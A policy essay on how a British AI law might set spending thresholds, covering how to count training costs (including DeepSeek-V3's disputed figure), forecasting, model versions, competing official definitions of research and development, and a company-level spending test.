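The third principle exempts work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering child abuse images from training data or testing whether a model could help with an attack. In the table, this work costs £5 million, and exempting it doesn't change the result. For a developer at £98 million, the exemption would matter a great deal, because counting safety testing would give that developer a reason to do less of it. The word "only" is hard to apply. Training a model to follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and developers will be tempted to call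 that safety work. Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify each exemption in writing, in enough detail for an auditor to check.

#### Estimates, reports and updates

Both documents accept estimates, since nobody can measure everything. The Forum would allow any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. With a £100 million threshold, a model that cost £104 million could then be reported as costing £99 million. This is harmless in most cases, and easy to fix by requiring a more careful count from anyone within, say, 10% of the threshold.

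Casper and colleagues propose that a developer submit an itemised report with its estimates. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, explain any exemption or estimate, and show the calculation. They concede that the reports would be a burden and would contain sensitive information. But without the reports, a regulator would receive only a single number and could not tell an £80 million model from a £165 million one.

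Their sixth principle, separate triggers for cost and compute, becomes more useful as cheaper ways of computing spread. The Forum would count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, but lower-precision operations can cost less. Denain and Wu's figures for Nvidia's H800 chip imply that it can do about 1.5 times as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. At the same utilisation, switching to the 8-bit format cuts the cost of a given number of operations by about a third. A developer could then train a model of the same size on the same data for about £80 million instead of £120 million.

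This also supports the seventh principle, which is to update the thresholds and accounting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months. A British minister could revise technical guidance that often. Changing the £100 million threshold would probably need a slower procedure, and companies would complain, with some justification, if it changed halfway through a two-year project.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

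The best-known dispute over the cost of a model concerns DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those chip-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

DeepSeek says in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Popular accounts, however, presented the cost of the final run as the cost of the model. The $2 was also a notional rent, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025).

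Patel and colleagues compare citing the $6 million to quoting one line from a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. V3 also uses a memory-saving technique that took a DeepSeek team several months to develop and first appeared in an earlier model, V2. The server totals cover more than V3, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two companies used them for trading and serving customers as well as research.

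The teacher model that Casper and colleagues found missing from V3's total came from DeepSeek's R1 series, which specialises in reasoning. A later version of the *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) paper reports that 512 chips ran for about 198 hours to train a first version, R1-Zero, and then about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating data took another 5,000 chip-hours. That comes to around 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent of $2 per chip-hour. If V3's teacher cost about as much, including it would raise V3's total by only 5%.

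This comparison is rough. The public R1 was built on V3's base model, so V3's teacher must have been another model in the series, whose cost DeepSeek has not published. The R1 figure also leaves out preliminary experiments with a smaller model. Still, experiments and research probably account for much more of the omitted spending than the teacher.

A fuller count probably would not have put V3 over £100 million. If DeepSeek's final runs were as small a share of its research computing as OpenAI's were in 2024, V3's $5.6 million would imply about $58 million in total. The $5.6 million figure is a bad guide to what it takes to create a model like V3, but V3 would still be exempt at ten times that cost.

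A few months later, news reports similarly gave R1's cost as $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that this was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. A law that counted only the latest stage of training would have put the cost of one of the most talked-about models of 2025 below $300,000.

### Forecasting a model's cost

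A threshold for models "expected to cost" £100 million requires a forecast that only the developer has the information to make. Making it should not be a great burden, because developers have to reserve chips well in advance. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists the expected dates and compute of a training run among the things companies could tell governments before the run starts.

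The conversion from compute to money is simple. Denain and Wu divide the number of operations by what a chip can do in an hour, and multiply by the rent:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the developer achieves in practice. Performing 10^26 operations on H800 chips costs about $225 million at 25% utilisation and a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The cost is $120 million at 35% and $1.50, and $560 million at 15% and $3. A developer that has already run tests on its own cluster will know its utilisation much more precisely than this range, and its rent exactly.

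Forecasts of chip-hours can be accurate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and training data and got 2.5 million chip-hours, against the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The dollar figures were much further apart, at $2.9 million and $5.6 million, almost entirely because of different assumptions about price. But even the small error in hours matters near a threshold. A developer that forecast £90 million and underestimated by the same proportion would spend £101 million.

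The word "expected" is ambiguous because it could refer to the most likely cost or to the average cost, which is what statisticians mean by an expected value. Suppose a developer facing a £100 million threshold budgets £90 million and sees a 30% chance that problems will add another £40 million. The most likely cost, with a 70% chance, is £90 million, but the average is 0.7 × £90 million + 0.3 × £130 million, or £102 million, which is over the threshold. A law could avoid this ambiguity by setting a probability, for example by covering any model with at least a one-in-four chance of costing more than £100 million.

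A British threshold would also have a currency problem, because developers often pay for computing in dollars. A $130 million budget is £100 million at $1.30 to the pound, £104 million at $1.25 and £96 million at $1.35. The law would need to specify the date of the exchange rate, as SB 1047 did for cloud prices.

#### When to forecast, and what to do about overruns

The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose systemic risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or of expecting to meet it. The Commission reasons that developers can tell beforehand because large training runs involve "upfront allocation of compute resources", according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign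 code of practice* reports that the notification must include the compute estimate and the method behind it.

Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify should arise when the developer commits resources to pretraining, though they add that the EU still needs to clarify how certain a developer must be that it will meet the threshold. This timing would work well for a spending threshold, particularly under a broad count. By the time the invented developer commits to its final run, it may already have spent £85 million on experiments, failed runs, synthetic data, the teacher model and human data. It then has to forecast only the remaining £80 million, and almost any plausible forecast would put it over the threshold. Under a final-run count, it would have to forecast the entire £60 million, with no past spending to count toward the total.

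Some training runs will still cost more than forecast. DeepSeek reported as remarkable that V3's training had no irrecoverable failures and never had to go back to an earlier version. A law could require a new estimate at fixed points, such as the end of pretraining, the start of any large round of post-training, and release. A developer that unexpectedly passed £100 million would have to notify the regulator within two weeks, as in the EU, and complete its safety plan and testing before releasing the model. It would face no penalty if its original forecast was reasonable.

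Some duties can't wait until a developer's spending reaches the threshold. A developer can write a safety plan late, but it can't go back and protect a half-trained model from theft, or keep dangerous biology papers out of data the model has already learned from. For these duties, the law could set a lower figure, perhaps £80 million, at which a developer has to take precautions in case an overrun takes it past the main threshold.

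Forecasts can also be too high. A developer might expect to spend £110 million but stop at £70 million because the model is no longer improving. The simplest rule would release the developer from further duties once it reports the final cost. Arguably, the duties should remain if the model turned out to be as capable as planned, but then the test would no longer be based on spending.

### Separating the versions of one model

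Developers usually keep updating their models. Erben, Negele and colleagues note that frequent updates, especially OpenAI's, make it increasingly hard to tell a new model from a modified one. Suppose the hypothetical developer makes four versions of its £60 million base model and spends £20 million on post-training for each. Each version costs £80 million including the base, but the four together cost £140 million because the base is paid for only once.

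Denain and Wu already count the base only once when a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version. The Forum accepts that versions can differ in their abilities, but suggests that when several pass a threshold, the developer should report only the best one in each six-month period. That is a sensible way to limit paperwork, but it doesn't help with the four £80 million versions, because none of them passes the threshold.

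A British law could adapt the EU's rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that such a company generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the British law applied the same fraction to a developer's spending on its own new versions, £20 million of post-training on an £80 million model would not create a new model, because it is only a quarter of the original cost. The law would instead add the £20 million to the old model's total. The second version would bring that total to exactly £100 million and the third to £120 million, so a law with a threshold of "over £100 million" would cover the family from the third version on.

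If the cost of every update is added to the cost of the base model indefinitely, minor changes can eventually push the total over a threshold. A developer that spends £60 million on a base model and £5 million a month on updates reaches £100 million after eight months, even if the updates only fix spelling mistakes. To limit this, a rule could start a new count with each new pretraining run, or count only the base model and updates from the previous 12 months.

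## What counts as research and development

A developer-level test adds up what a company spends on AI research and development (R&D) in a year. This avoids having to divide costs between models, but it requires a definition of R&D. Official definitions already exist for economic statistics, tax relief and company accounts, and anyone drafting a British bill would be tempted to borrow one. However, these definitions differ on what counts as R&D in the same AI project.

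### The OECD's five criteria

The usual definition of research and development (R&D) for statistics comes from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The manual defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of existing knowledge. This includes basic research, which has no particular application in view; applied research, which has a practical aim; and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge and produces more of it to create or improve a product. An activity must meet five criteria to count as R&D.

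- Novel: in a business, the findings must be new to the company and not already in use in its industry. Copying and reverse engineering don't count.
- Creative: the work must aim at original ideas rather than routine changes, and a researcher has to contribute.
- Uncertain: at the start, nobody can say precisely what the result will be, or how much time and money it will take.
- Systematic: the company plans and budgets the work and keeps records.
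- Transferable or reproducible: the company writes its results down so that other researchers could use them, even if only its own staff may see them.

Failed experiments count, because a negative result is also knowledge. Software development counts only if finishing the software depends on a scientific or technological advance. Writing a business application with known methods does not count. Neither does customising a product for a particular use, unless doing so adds knowledge that significantly improves the underlying program.

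The OECD's treatment of very expensive projects could greatly reduce how much frontier AI spending counts as R&D. Its example is the first nuclear power station of a new type. The station may consist almost entirely of existing technology and may supply electricity while engineers learn from it, and the OECD counts only the additional cost that comes from its experimental nature. Suppose a developer spends £300 million training a model that it intends to sell, and a version without any untested features would have cost £250 million. By analogy, only £50 million would count as R&D, and the developer would fall below a £100 million threshold.

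### The British tax definition

British companies can claim tax relief on R&D, as defined in HMRC's *CIRD81910* (2023), a page of the tax authority's manual. *The Research and Development (Prescribed Activities) Regulations 2023* (2023) give the definition legal force. R&D takes place when a project seeks an advance in science or technology. Activities count if they directly help to resolve scientific or technological uncertainty, as does some support work, such as maintaining the computers that researchers use.

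The advance has to be in the overall knowledge or capability of a field, which means what is public or what a competent professional could readily deduce from public knowledge. A company that is only catching up with its field is not doing R&D, even if the work is new to its staff.

Trade secrets are an exception, and AI developers have many of them. If one company has solved a problem and kept the solution secret, another company that solves it independently is still doing R&D. If five developers each spend £200 million discovering the same secret training technique, the British definition counts the full amount as R&D for each of them. On a strict reading of the OECD's novelty criterion, only the first developer's spending counts, because the industry is already using the technique when the others discover it.

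Work that uses routine methods can count as R&D if the question it addresses is not routine. HMRC gives the example of searching for new drug molecules with an ordinary computer program, which counts because it helps to resolve a scientific uncertainty. Similarly, running familiar training code on thousands of chips can be R&D if the developer is testing a new idea. Another HMRC example is close to the bank's fraud detector. Adapting market research software to analyse customers' spending patterns is not R&D if it doesn't advance software as a field.

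HMRC's definition of research and development excludes "fine-tuning" that does not materially affect the underlying science or technology. In the guidelines, the word means small adjustments of any kind, but AI developers use it for a stage of training that can cost millions of pounds. An AI law that copied this wording would give developers an argument for leaving that stage out of their research and development spending.

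HMRC's software guidance, *CIRD81960*, which was written for the previous version of the guidelines, says that work that once qualified may stop qualifying as solutions become widely known. It also says that HMRC's computer specialists don't claim to be competent professionals in a company's particular project, and that in a dispute caseworkers may ask the company's own expert to explain why a problem was hard. An AI regulator would be in a weaker position, because AI developers employ many of the people who can judge whether a frontier training problem was hard.

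### The American tax definitions

American tax law has a broad definition of research and a narrow one. The broad one is in section 174A of the Internal Revenue Code, *Domestic Research or Experimental Expenditures*, which lets companies deduct research costs from their taxable income. It treats any spending on developing any software as research. A retailer that pays 1,000 programmers $120,000 each to maintain and extend its systems could therefore have close to $120 million of research spending, depending on how much of their time they devote to new functions.

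*Guidance on Amortization of Specified Research or Experimental Expenditures under Section 174* (2023), from the American tax authority, the IRS, explains an almost identical clause in an earlier version of the law. Under that guidance, software development counts whether or not it involves an experiment. Designing, coding and testing count, as do upgrades that let a program do something it couldn't do before. Buying and configuring a program does not count, nor does fixing bugs in a company's own program after the company has put it into service.

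It is unclear whether training a model is software development as the IRS defines it. The IRS defines software as code that makes a computer perform a function, and generally excludes data. A trained model is mostly a file of numbers, produced by an automated process rather than written by a programmer. Training is not on the IRS's list of development activities, although the list is not exhaustive. An ambitious training run would probably count as ordinary research anyway, so the question matters more for routine runs and fine-tuning.

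A company must meet the narrow definition to get a tax credit. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for increasing research activities*, the company must be trying to discover technological information useful for a new or improved product, process or software, and substantially all of the work must be part of a process of experimentation. The regulation, the eCFR's *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, describes that process as identifying an uncertainty, identifying one or more alternatives that might resolve it, and evaluating them, for example by simulation or systematic trial and error.

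Uncertainty here depends on what the company itself knows. The work does not have to go beyond the common knowledge of skilled professionals, so a developer can qualify while working out something its rivals have already published, provided it is not just reproducing their product from the published details.

"Substantially all" means at least 80%, usually measured by cost, and if a project meets that threshold, the rest generally counts too. A developer that spent $200 million in the same proportions as Olmo 3, with 82% going to experiments and other development work, could arguably count all $200 million, even if it learned nothing from the final run. If the final run instead took 25% of the spending and was routine, the project as a whole would fail the test, and the developer could count only the experimental parts, worth $150 million.

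The credit has an extra test for software that a company writes for its own administration, including finance and risk management. To pass, the software must offer a substantial, measurable improvement, carry significant economic risk and have no commercial equivalent. If customers are expected to account for at least 10% of the software's use, the company can count a quarter of the cost without passing the extra test. If the work was experimental and all the costs were of the right type, an American bank that spent $120 million on a fraud detector might therefore be able to count $120 million, $30 million or none of it as qualifying research.

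The credit covers wages, supplies and rented computers, but not equipment that depreciates. A developer that rents $150 million of computing for research can include the rent, while one that does the same research on its own chips can't include their price or depreciation. Generally, 65% of payments to outside contractors counts. Research done outside the United States doesn't count, and a British law that similarly counted only research done in the United Kingdom would miss any developer that trained its models abroad.

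### Company accounts

Accounting standards have looser definitions, because accountants mainly need to know when to record a cost. The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (IAS 38, 2004) defines research as "original and planned investigation" in the hope of gaining new scientific or technical knowledge. It defines development as using research findings or other existing knowledge to plan or design something new or much better, such as a product, process or system, before the company starts selling or using it. The definition of development does not require the result to be new to the industry or the outcome to be uncertain.

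The company charges research to that year's expenses. It records development spending as an asset, or capitalises it, only after establishing that the project is technically and commercially feasible, as IAS Plus' *IAS 38*, a summary of the standard, explains. Moore Global's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets* lists six things that the company has to demonstrate:

- completing the asset is technically feasible,
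- the company intends to complete it,
- the company can use or sell it,
- the company has the technical, financial and other resources to finish,
- future economic benefits are probable,
- the company can measure the spending reliably.

Capitalisation can keep a large project below a yearly threshold. Suppose a developer spends £150 million on a model in one year, £60 million of it before the model meets the conditions for capitalisation and £90 million after. The first year's accounts show an R&D expense of £60 million, and the other £90 million becomes an asset, which the company might write off at £30 million a year for three years after release. The yearly expense never reaches a threshold of £100 million. A law can avoid this by counting money when the company spends it, whether or not the accounts show it as an expense.

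The problem may be smaller in practice, because a developer often can't tell how good a model will be until late in training. If a company can't separate the research phase of a project from the development phase, IAS 38 treats all the spending as research, and the full £150 million goes into the first year.

The main American standard, ASC 730, defines research and development in similar terms but generally makes companies treat both as expenses straight away, so the same project would normally show £150 million in the first year. But chips that an AI developer can reuse on other projects go on the balance sheet first, and only their depreciation during research counts as R&D. Software also has separate rules, under which companies capitalise some costs once a program has reached a certain stage. Two developers with identical projects could therefore report quite different R&D figures if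 one follows international standards and the other American ones.

### Six activities under each definition

The table applies the definitions to simple versions of six activities. In the second row, a company repeats its own earlier training run with newer data. In another row, a bank uses known methods to build a detector for its own payments. In the last row, a software company pays for AI agents that add features to a product it sells.

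| Activity | OECD | UK tax | US research credit | US software rule | IAS 38 | ASC 730 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-size pretraining run | At least in part | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat run with a known recipe | No | No | No | Possibly | If the model is much better | If the model is much better |
| Bank's fraud-detection model | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning an open model on company documents | No | No | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly | No |
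| Buying an AI assistant for staff | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI agents that write product code | Only for a technical advance | Only for a technical advance | Only for experiments | Yes | If the product is much better | If the product is much better |

The definitions differ mainly because they compare the work with different things. The OECD compares it with what the industry already uses, HMRC with what is public, and the American credit with what the company knows. Accountants require the product to be new or much better, but the knowledge behind it can be old. The American software rule makes no comparison, so it covers a lot of ordinary programming.

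It is unclear whether the record-size run counts as R&D. HMRC recognises "system uncertainty", where engineers understand every component but can't readily deduce how to combine them into a working whole. A training run across tens of thousands of chips seems a good example. But a developer could say that the experiments had already answered the technical questions and that the final run was production. HMRC considers R&D finished when the uncertainty is resolved, or when a prototype has all the functions of the final product. Under the OECD's rule for power stations, much of the run could fall outside R&D even if some of it was experimental.

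The bank's detector counts as development under IAS 38 because the bank is applying existing knowledge to a new system. ASC 730 excludes systems for a company's own administration, so the detector falls under the separate rules for internal software. A bank that invented a better detection algorithm would have a much stronger claim to be doing research and development under the OECD and British definitions, which would put it closer to a threshold meant for frontier AI.

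Fine-tuning on company documents is hard to classify under the American software rule. If a model can answer questions about the company's contracts only after fine-tuning, that looks like an upgrade with new functionality. In Britain, HMRC would probably treat it like other customisation, which it considers unlikely to qualify when the result is within the existing software's capability.

Payments for AI agents are also hard to classify. Under the American R&D tax credit, the fee might be treated as computer rental, which counts in full, contract research, which counts at 65%, or an ordinary software subscription, which may not count at all. A $20 million bill for experimental work could therefore count as $20 million, $13 million or nothing. The OECD's definition requires a human contribution to the creative part of R&D, so a developer whose agents designed and ran experiments without a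 researcher could argue that the work was not R&D, even though it might be some of the most consequential work in the company.

All six definitions exclude the purchase of an AI assistant. In a similar example in the American regulation, a retailer compares several vendors' warehouse programs and picks one, which does not count as a process of experimentation. A law firm could spend £110 million on AI licences for its staff and have no R&D. Excluding such purchases is an advantage of an R&D test over one that counts all AI spending, because most companies that use AI buy it from someone else.

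### New work and dangerous work

Novelty and uncertainty are useful criteria for rewarding or measuring invention, but poor guides to what a model can do. A small company that spends £2 million on a new method for compressing speech recognition models has spent £2 million on R&D under nearly every definition. A developer that spends £300 million applying an established training method to more data may have spent very little on R&D, even if the resulting model is far better at finding security flaws.

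This gap could widen as developers get better at training. Standard formulas already give estimates fairly close to the amount of computing that DeepSeek reported for V3. If a developer can predict the cost of a run and how well the model will perform, it becomes harder to call the run uncertain. HMRC's warning that old work may stop qualifying would then apply to some of the largest runs in the world. I doubt this has happened yet at the frontier, because predicting a model's average error is much easier than predicting which new abilities it will have. But a developer trying to stay below a threshold would emphasise how well it can predict average error, and a regulator would need detailed evidence about the prediction of new abilities to rebut this.

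Distillation may also fall outside the definition of R&D. The OECD excludes imitation and reverse engineering because they yield no novel knowledge, and training a model to reproduce a rival's outputs closely resembles imitation. Some of this work might still count under the British rule on trade secrets, but not if the developer used a published technique and needed only routine engineering. The R&D total would therefore often omit part of the cost of the cheap near-frontier models that already tend to fall below a spending threshold.

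The definitions of research and development include a lot of safety research, since work such as finding out why a model deceives its users is novel, uncertain and usually well documented. A law that used one of these definitions would need a separate exemption for safety work.

Updates after release are also hard to classify. The American research tax credit excludes research on a product after it is ready for commercial sale, though a substantial improvement can start a new project. HMRC and the OECD both allow R&D to restart when a product in use raises a new technical problem. A developer that improves its model every month would have to separate the improvements that resolved an uncertainty from those that only needed more training. The OECD concedes that companies with large projects often cannot distinguish R&D from other spending. Its examples are defence and aerospace, where products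 change much less often than AI models.

Tax relief gives companies a reason to describe their work as R&D, while a regulatory threshold based on R&D spending would give them a reason not to. HMRC's *Purpose, scope and background (part 1)*, updated in January 2025, says the authority still sees many misunderstandings of what qualifies. An AI regulator would face the same unclear boundary.

A law doesn't have to settle these arguments case by case. It can set a convention instead, as the OECD sometimes does. Under one OECD convention, countries can treat the first three phases of clinical trials as R&D for international comparisons without examining each trial's novelty, while a trial after approval counts only if it brings a further advance. The American software rule is another convention, though it is far too broad for this purpose. An AI law could state that all pretraining and post-training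 of general-purpose models counts, whether or not the training methods are new. The threshold would then measure spending on training and the work around it, even though the law would still call it "research and development".

### Official statistics on AI research

The US Census Bureau and Britain's Office for National Statistics survey companies about their R&D using definitions based on the Frascati Manual. The OECD uses the same manual for its international figures, according to its *Glossary, annexes and complementary material*. The survey figures are not well suited to estimating how many companies a threshold would cover.

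The manual's standard list of research fields has no entry for AI, but it includes fields such as computer and information sciences, electronic engineering and clinical medicine. The OECD's criteria for choosing a field include the knowledge that researchers draw on, the problem they study, their methods and the area of application. If a drug company spends £150 million on a model for designing molecules, the spending could reasonably go under computer science because of the methods used, or under medicine because of the model's purpose.

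A survey can add a question about AI, but if it asks what share of a company's R&D goes to AI, the answer is a share of the company's R&D total under the Frascati definition. That total excludes routine training runs, and for an experimental run that also produces a commercial model, the company may have reported only the additional cost of the experiment. The published results also group companies, partly to protect their confidentiality. A total of £1 billion could come from two developers spending £500 million each or from 100 companies spending £10 million each. A £100 million threshold would cover two companies in the first case and none in the second.

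### The European exemption for research

The EU's AI Act exempts research that a spending test would count. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, which Lenhart, Adams and colleagues reproduce in a review of AI definitions for Aspen Digital, ends with an exception for models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer that spends £400 million on an experimental model therefore comes into scope under an R&D spending test, but the model stays outside the Act's definition while the work remains research.

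The exception makes sense for a university group or a company trying out ideas it may abandon. It fits less well with the Act's notification duty, which can arise before a large model has finished training. One way to reconcile the two is to apply the exception only to models that the developer doesn't plan to release, but that would still exempt a powerful model that a company kept for its own research. The Commons committee's concern about internal use applies to such models. A spending test could cover their developer before any release. But if the same law copied the European exception, the developer's research spending would make it subject to the law, while its unreleased research models would be exempt from the duties.

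## Defining frontier research by a developer's yearly spending

A law on frontier AI can include its own definition of research rather than borrow one from tax or accounting rules. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers one tied to a company's yearly spending. Under its sample wording, a developer would become subject to frontier regulation if it spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. The paper also leaves open what duties would apply, and mentions options ranging from publishing safety information to the continuous inspections that nuclear plants face.

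They call this entity-based regulation because the company's characteristics trigger the duties, regardless of which model it trains or how customers use it. They don't reject all regulation of uses, but think it can easily burden ordinary businesses. Their example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. A small firm that posted a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the post. A threshold based on the developer's spending would not apply to that firm.

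### The argument for testing the company

The case for a threshold based on the company starts with how quickly thresholds based on a model's properties go out of date. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, rather than the far larger training run many people had expected, and o1 did better the more computing power it used when answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

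Arnold and Bernardo had considered the same development a few months earlier and still preferred, for now, compute thresholds to developer-level ones. They point out that, of two models given the same compute at the time of use, the one with more training compute tends to do better. Training compute can therefore remain a decent guide even when it is no longer the only factor. To keep thresholds current, they propose that a competent body regularly review and update them within limits set by law. The Center for Data Innovation similarly wants Congress to commission a capability-based definition that changes as models do.

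Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regulators could keep up, because disputes over what counts as training compute go well beyond synthetic data and failed runs. For example, if a regulated model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a cheap but powerful model, regulators would have to decide whether the cheap model is regulated too.

A yearly company total makes most of these questions easier to answer, because every development cost counts, whichever model it belongs to. But if models start to learn continuously while they serve customers, it would still be unclear which costs count as development, because the same chip-hour would be used for both training and service. A company that spends $700 million on research and $600 million on running such a model could be above or below a $1 billion threshold, depending on how much of the running cost counts.

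Some of the evidence against compute thresholds also applies to spending thresholds. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that uses extra computing when a model answers. With this technique, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini on its high setting. A company can use a technique like this while spending far less than $1 billion. If training-compute thresholds miss dangerous systems because of cheap improvements, thresholds based on company spending will miss many of the same systems.

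The next premise is that many risks come from a company's conduct rather than from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training secret, and a hostile government could steal it and build its own powerful models. The developer might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to catch saboteurs. Two models that are fairly safe separately might be dangerous together, for instance if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other knows unpublished details about making pathogens. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, which is partly why drug regulation can concentrate on products.

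This argument is good support for giving companies duties that cover all their activities, but much weaker support for using spending to choose the companies. A law could apply to any developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and then regulate that developer's security, hiring and internal use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid would bring many of the benefits they want, and call it a sensible intermediate step. California's SB 53 already mixes the two approaches, and most of its requirements depend on both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

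Company-wide duties solve the problem of deciding when an updated model is a new one. A regulator could require a developer to report every six months on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, and to report large changes in between. These requirements would apply whether the developer called a change a new model, an update or a product feature. The reports could become a formality, a risk that Goemans and colleagues list among the limits of regulating organisations, and a company with an impressive set of committees can still release a system recklessly.

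Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, and that legislators without technical training can follow the changes more easily. The first claim is only partly convincing. The list of leading companies may be fairly stable, but a spending threshold depends on their budgets, which have grown quickly. The second claim is stronger, because a legislator who could not judge whether 10^26 FLOP is still the right number can understand that a company has doubled its research budget.

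Their final premise is that a high threshold avoids effort that would do little good. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and officials with the skills to supervise them are scarce. A high threshold would let those officials concentrate on the largest developers and spare startups the paperwork. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, however, warns that tests of company size may catch large firms in other industries that are merely exploring AI. A spending test could do the same, depending on how the law defines the spending.

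A further advantage of a spending test over a test for dangerous capabilities is that it does not discourage developers from looking for those capabilities. If finding one brought a developer under regulation, the developer would have a reason not to look. However, a spending test does give companies a reason to spend less, or to appear to.

### The sample definition, phrase by phrase

The sample definition of covered research begins with "any activity intended to develop or train" advanced AI models. It therefore depends on an activity's purpose, whereas most of the official definitions depend on novelty. A training run that follows a known method counts in full, as do failed experiments. Researchers' wages and payments for data presumably count too.

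The wording is less clear about equipment. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion. If DeepSeek had bought them all in one year for covered research, and the law counted the full price at purchase, its spending would have exceeded $1 billion that year. If the law spread the price over four years, the servers would have added only $400 million a year. A statute using this definition would need a rule about when a company has "spent" the money.

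The models have to be "advanced", which Ball and Ramakrishnan do not define. They add "particularly deep neural networks", but this gives an example without excluding other models. If "advanced" means close to the current frontier, the definition excludes a bank that trains a model as good as the best ones of 2023. It covers almost every large AI project if the word means more sophisticated than traditional statistics. A court would probably interpret "advanced" using the rest of the sentence it appears in.

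Training has to use "extensive, diverse datasets of natural language or other modalities" (types of data, such as images or sound). The phrase describes how developers pretrain general models, but it excludes few other large systems. Self-driving programmes train on huge amounts of video and sensor readings, and a video site's recommendation system may learn from billions of clicks, searches and clips. The phrase also leaves a gap for frontier models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. A developer could argue that this is not training on a dataset. Adding "or tasks" after "datasets" would close the gap.

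The definition next refers to the developer's "express or foreseeable aim". This wording is slightly odd, because people foresee results rather than aims. It probably covers both a developer that says it wants a general model and one that should have expected to end up with one. That would stop a company from avoiding the definition by describing a general model as a customer-service tool in its project documents. But the company's lawyer could argue that a broad ability the company expected but did not aim for falls outside the definition. "With the purpose or foreseeable result" would be clearer.

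The research must aim to produce a model that can perform many kinds of intellectual task, solve problems in several domains, and show adaptability or reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". This requirement narrows the definition the most and is also the hardest part to apply, because a model can be far better than most people at mathematics but worse at learning a job over several months, and the wording gives no way to weigh one against the other.

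The human standard also stays fixed while models improve. As cheap general models catch up with typical people at more kinds of work, the phrase excludes fewer of them, until coverage depends mostly on the spending threshold. That is awkward for Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose main complaint about model-based tests is that they become outdated. Their company test needs a description of the models a company is trying to build in order to decide which spending counts, and that description will become outdated too.

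### Five programmes under the definition

The table applies the wording to five programmes with invented yearly budgets. At $1.30 to the pound, $1 billion is about £769 million.

| Programme | Budget, £ million | Extensive and diverse data | General, human-level abilities | Covered above $1 billion | Covered above £100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video site's recommendation system | 900 | Arguably | No | No | No |
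| Self-driving cars | 1,500 | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Protein model | 150 | Arguably | No | No | No |
| Coding company that further trains an open model | 130 | Depends on its own data | Arguably | No | Arguably |
| Bank's in-house language model | 120 | Yes, if trained from scratch | Probably | No | Probably |

The recommendation system is the easiest case. It may predict what people will watch better than any human could, but the definition excludes it because it has only one task, even though the video site spends more than either threshold.

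A self-driving car has to adapt to unfamiliar situations, and a good one may match a typical human driver. But driving is a single domain, so the programme probably falls outside the definition. That could change if engineers replace the specialised driving system with a general model that also answers passengers' questions, plans deliveries and controls warehouse robots. It would then be arguable that the whole £1.5 billion counts. If it did, the company would go from no covered spending to almost twice the $1 billion threshold without increasing its budget.

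The protein model fails the test for breadth no matter how good it is at biology. That suits a law about general-purpose models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expressly leave narrow systems to other rules. But a law meant to prevent biological attacks aided by any AI system should cover it, because a protein model can help someone design a toxin even if it can't do general tasks such as writing a letter.

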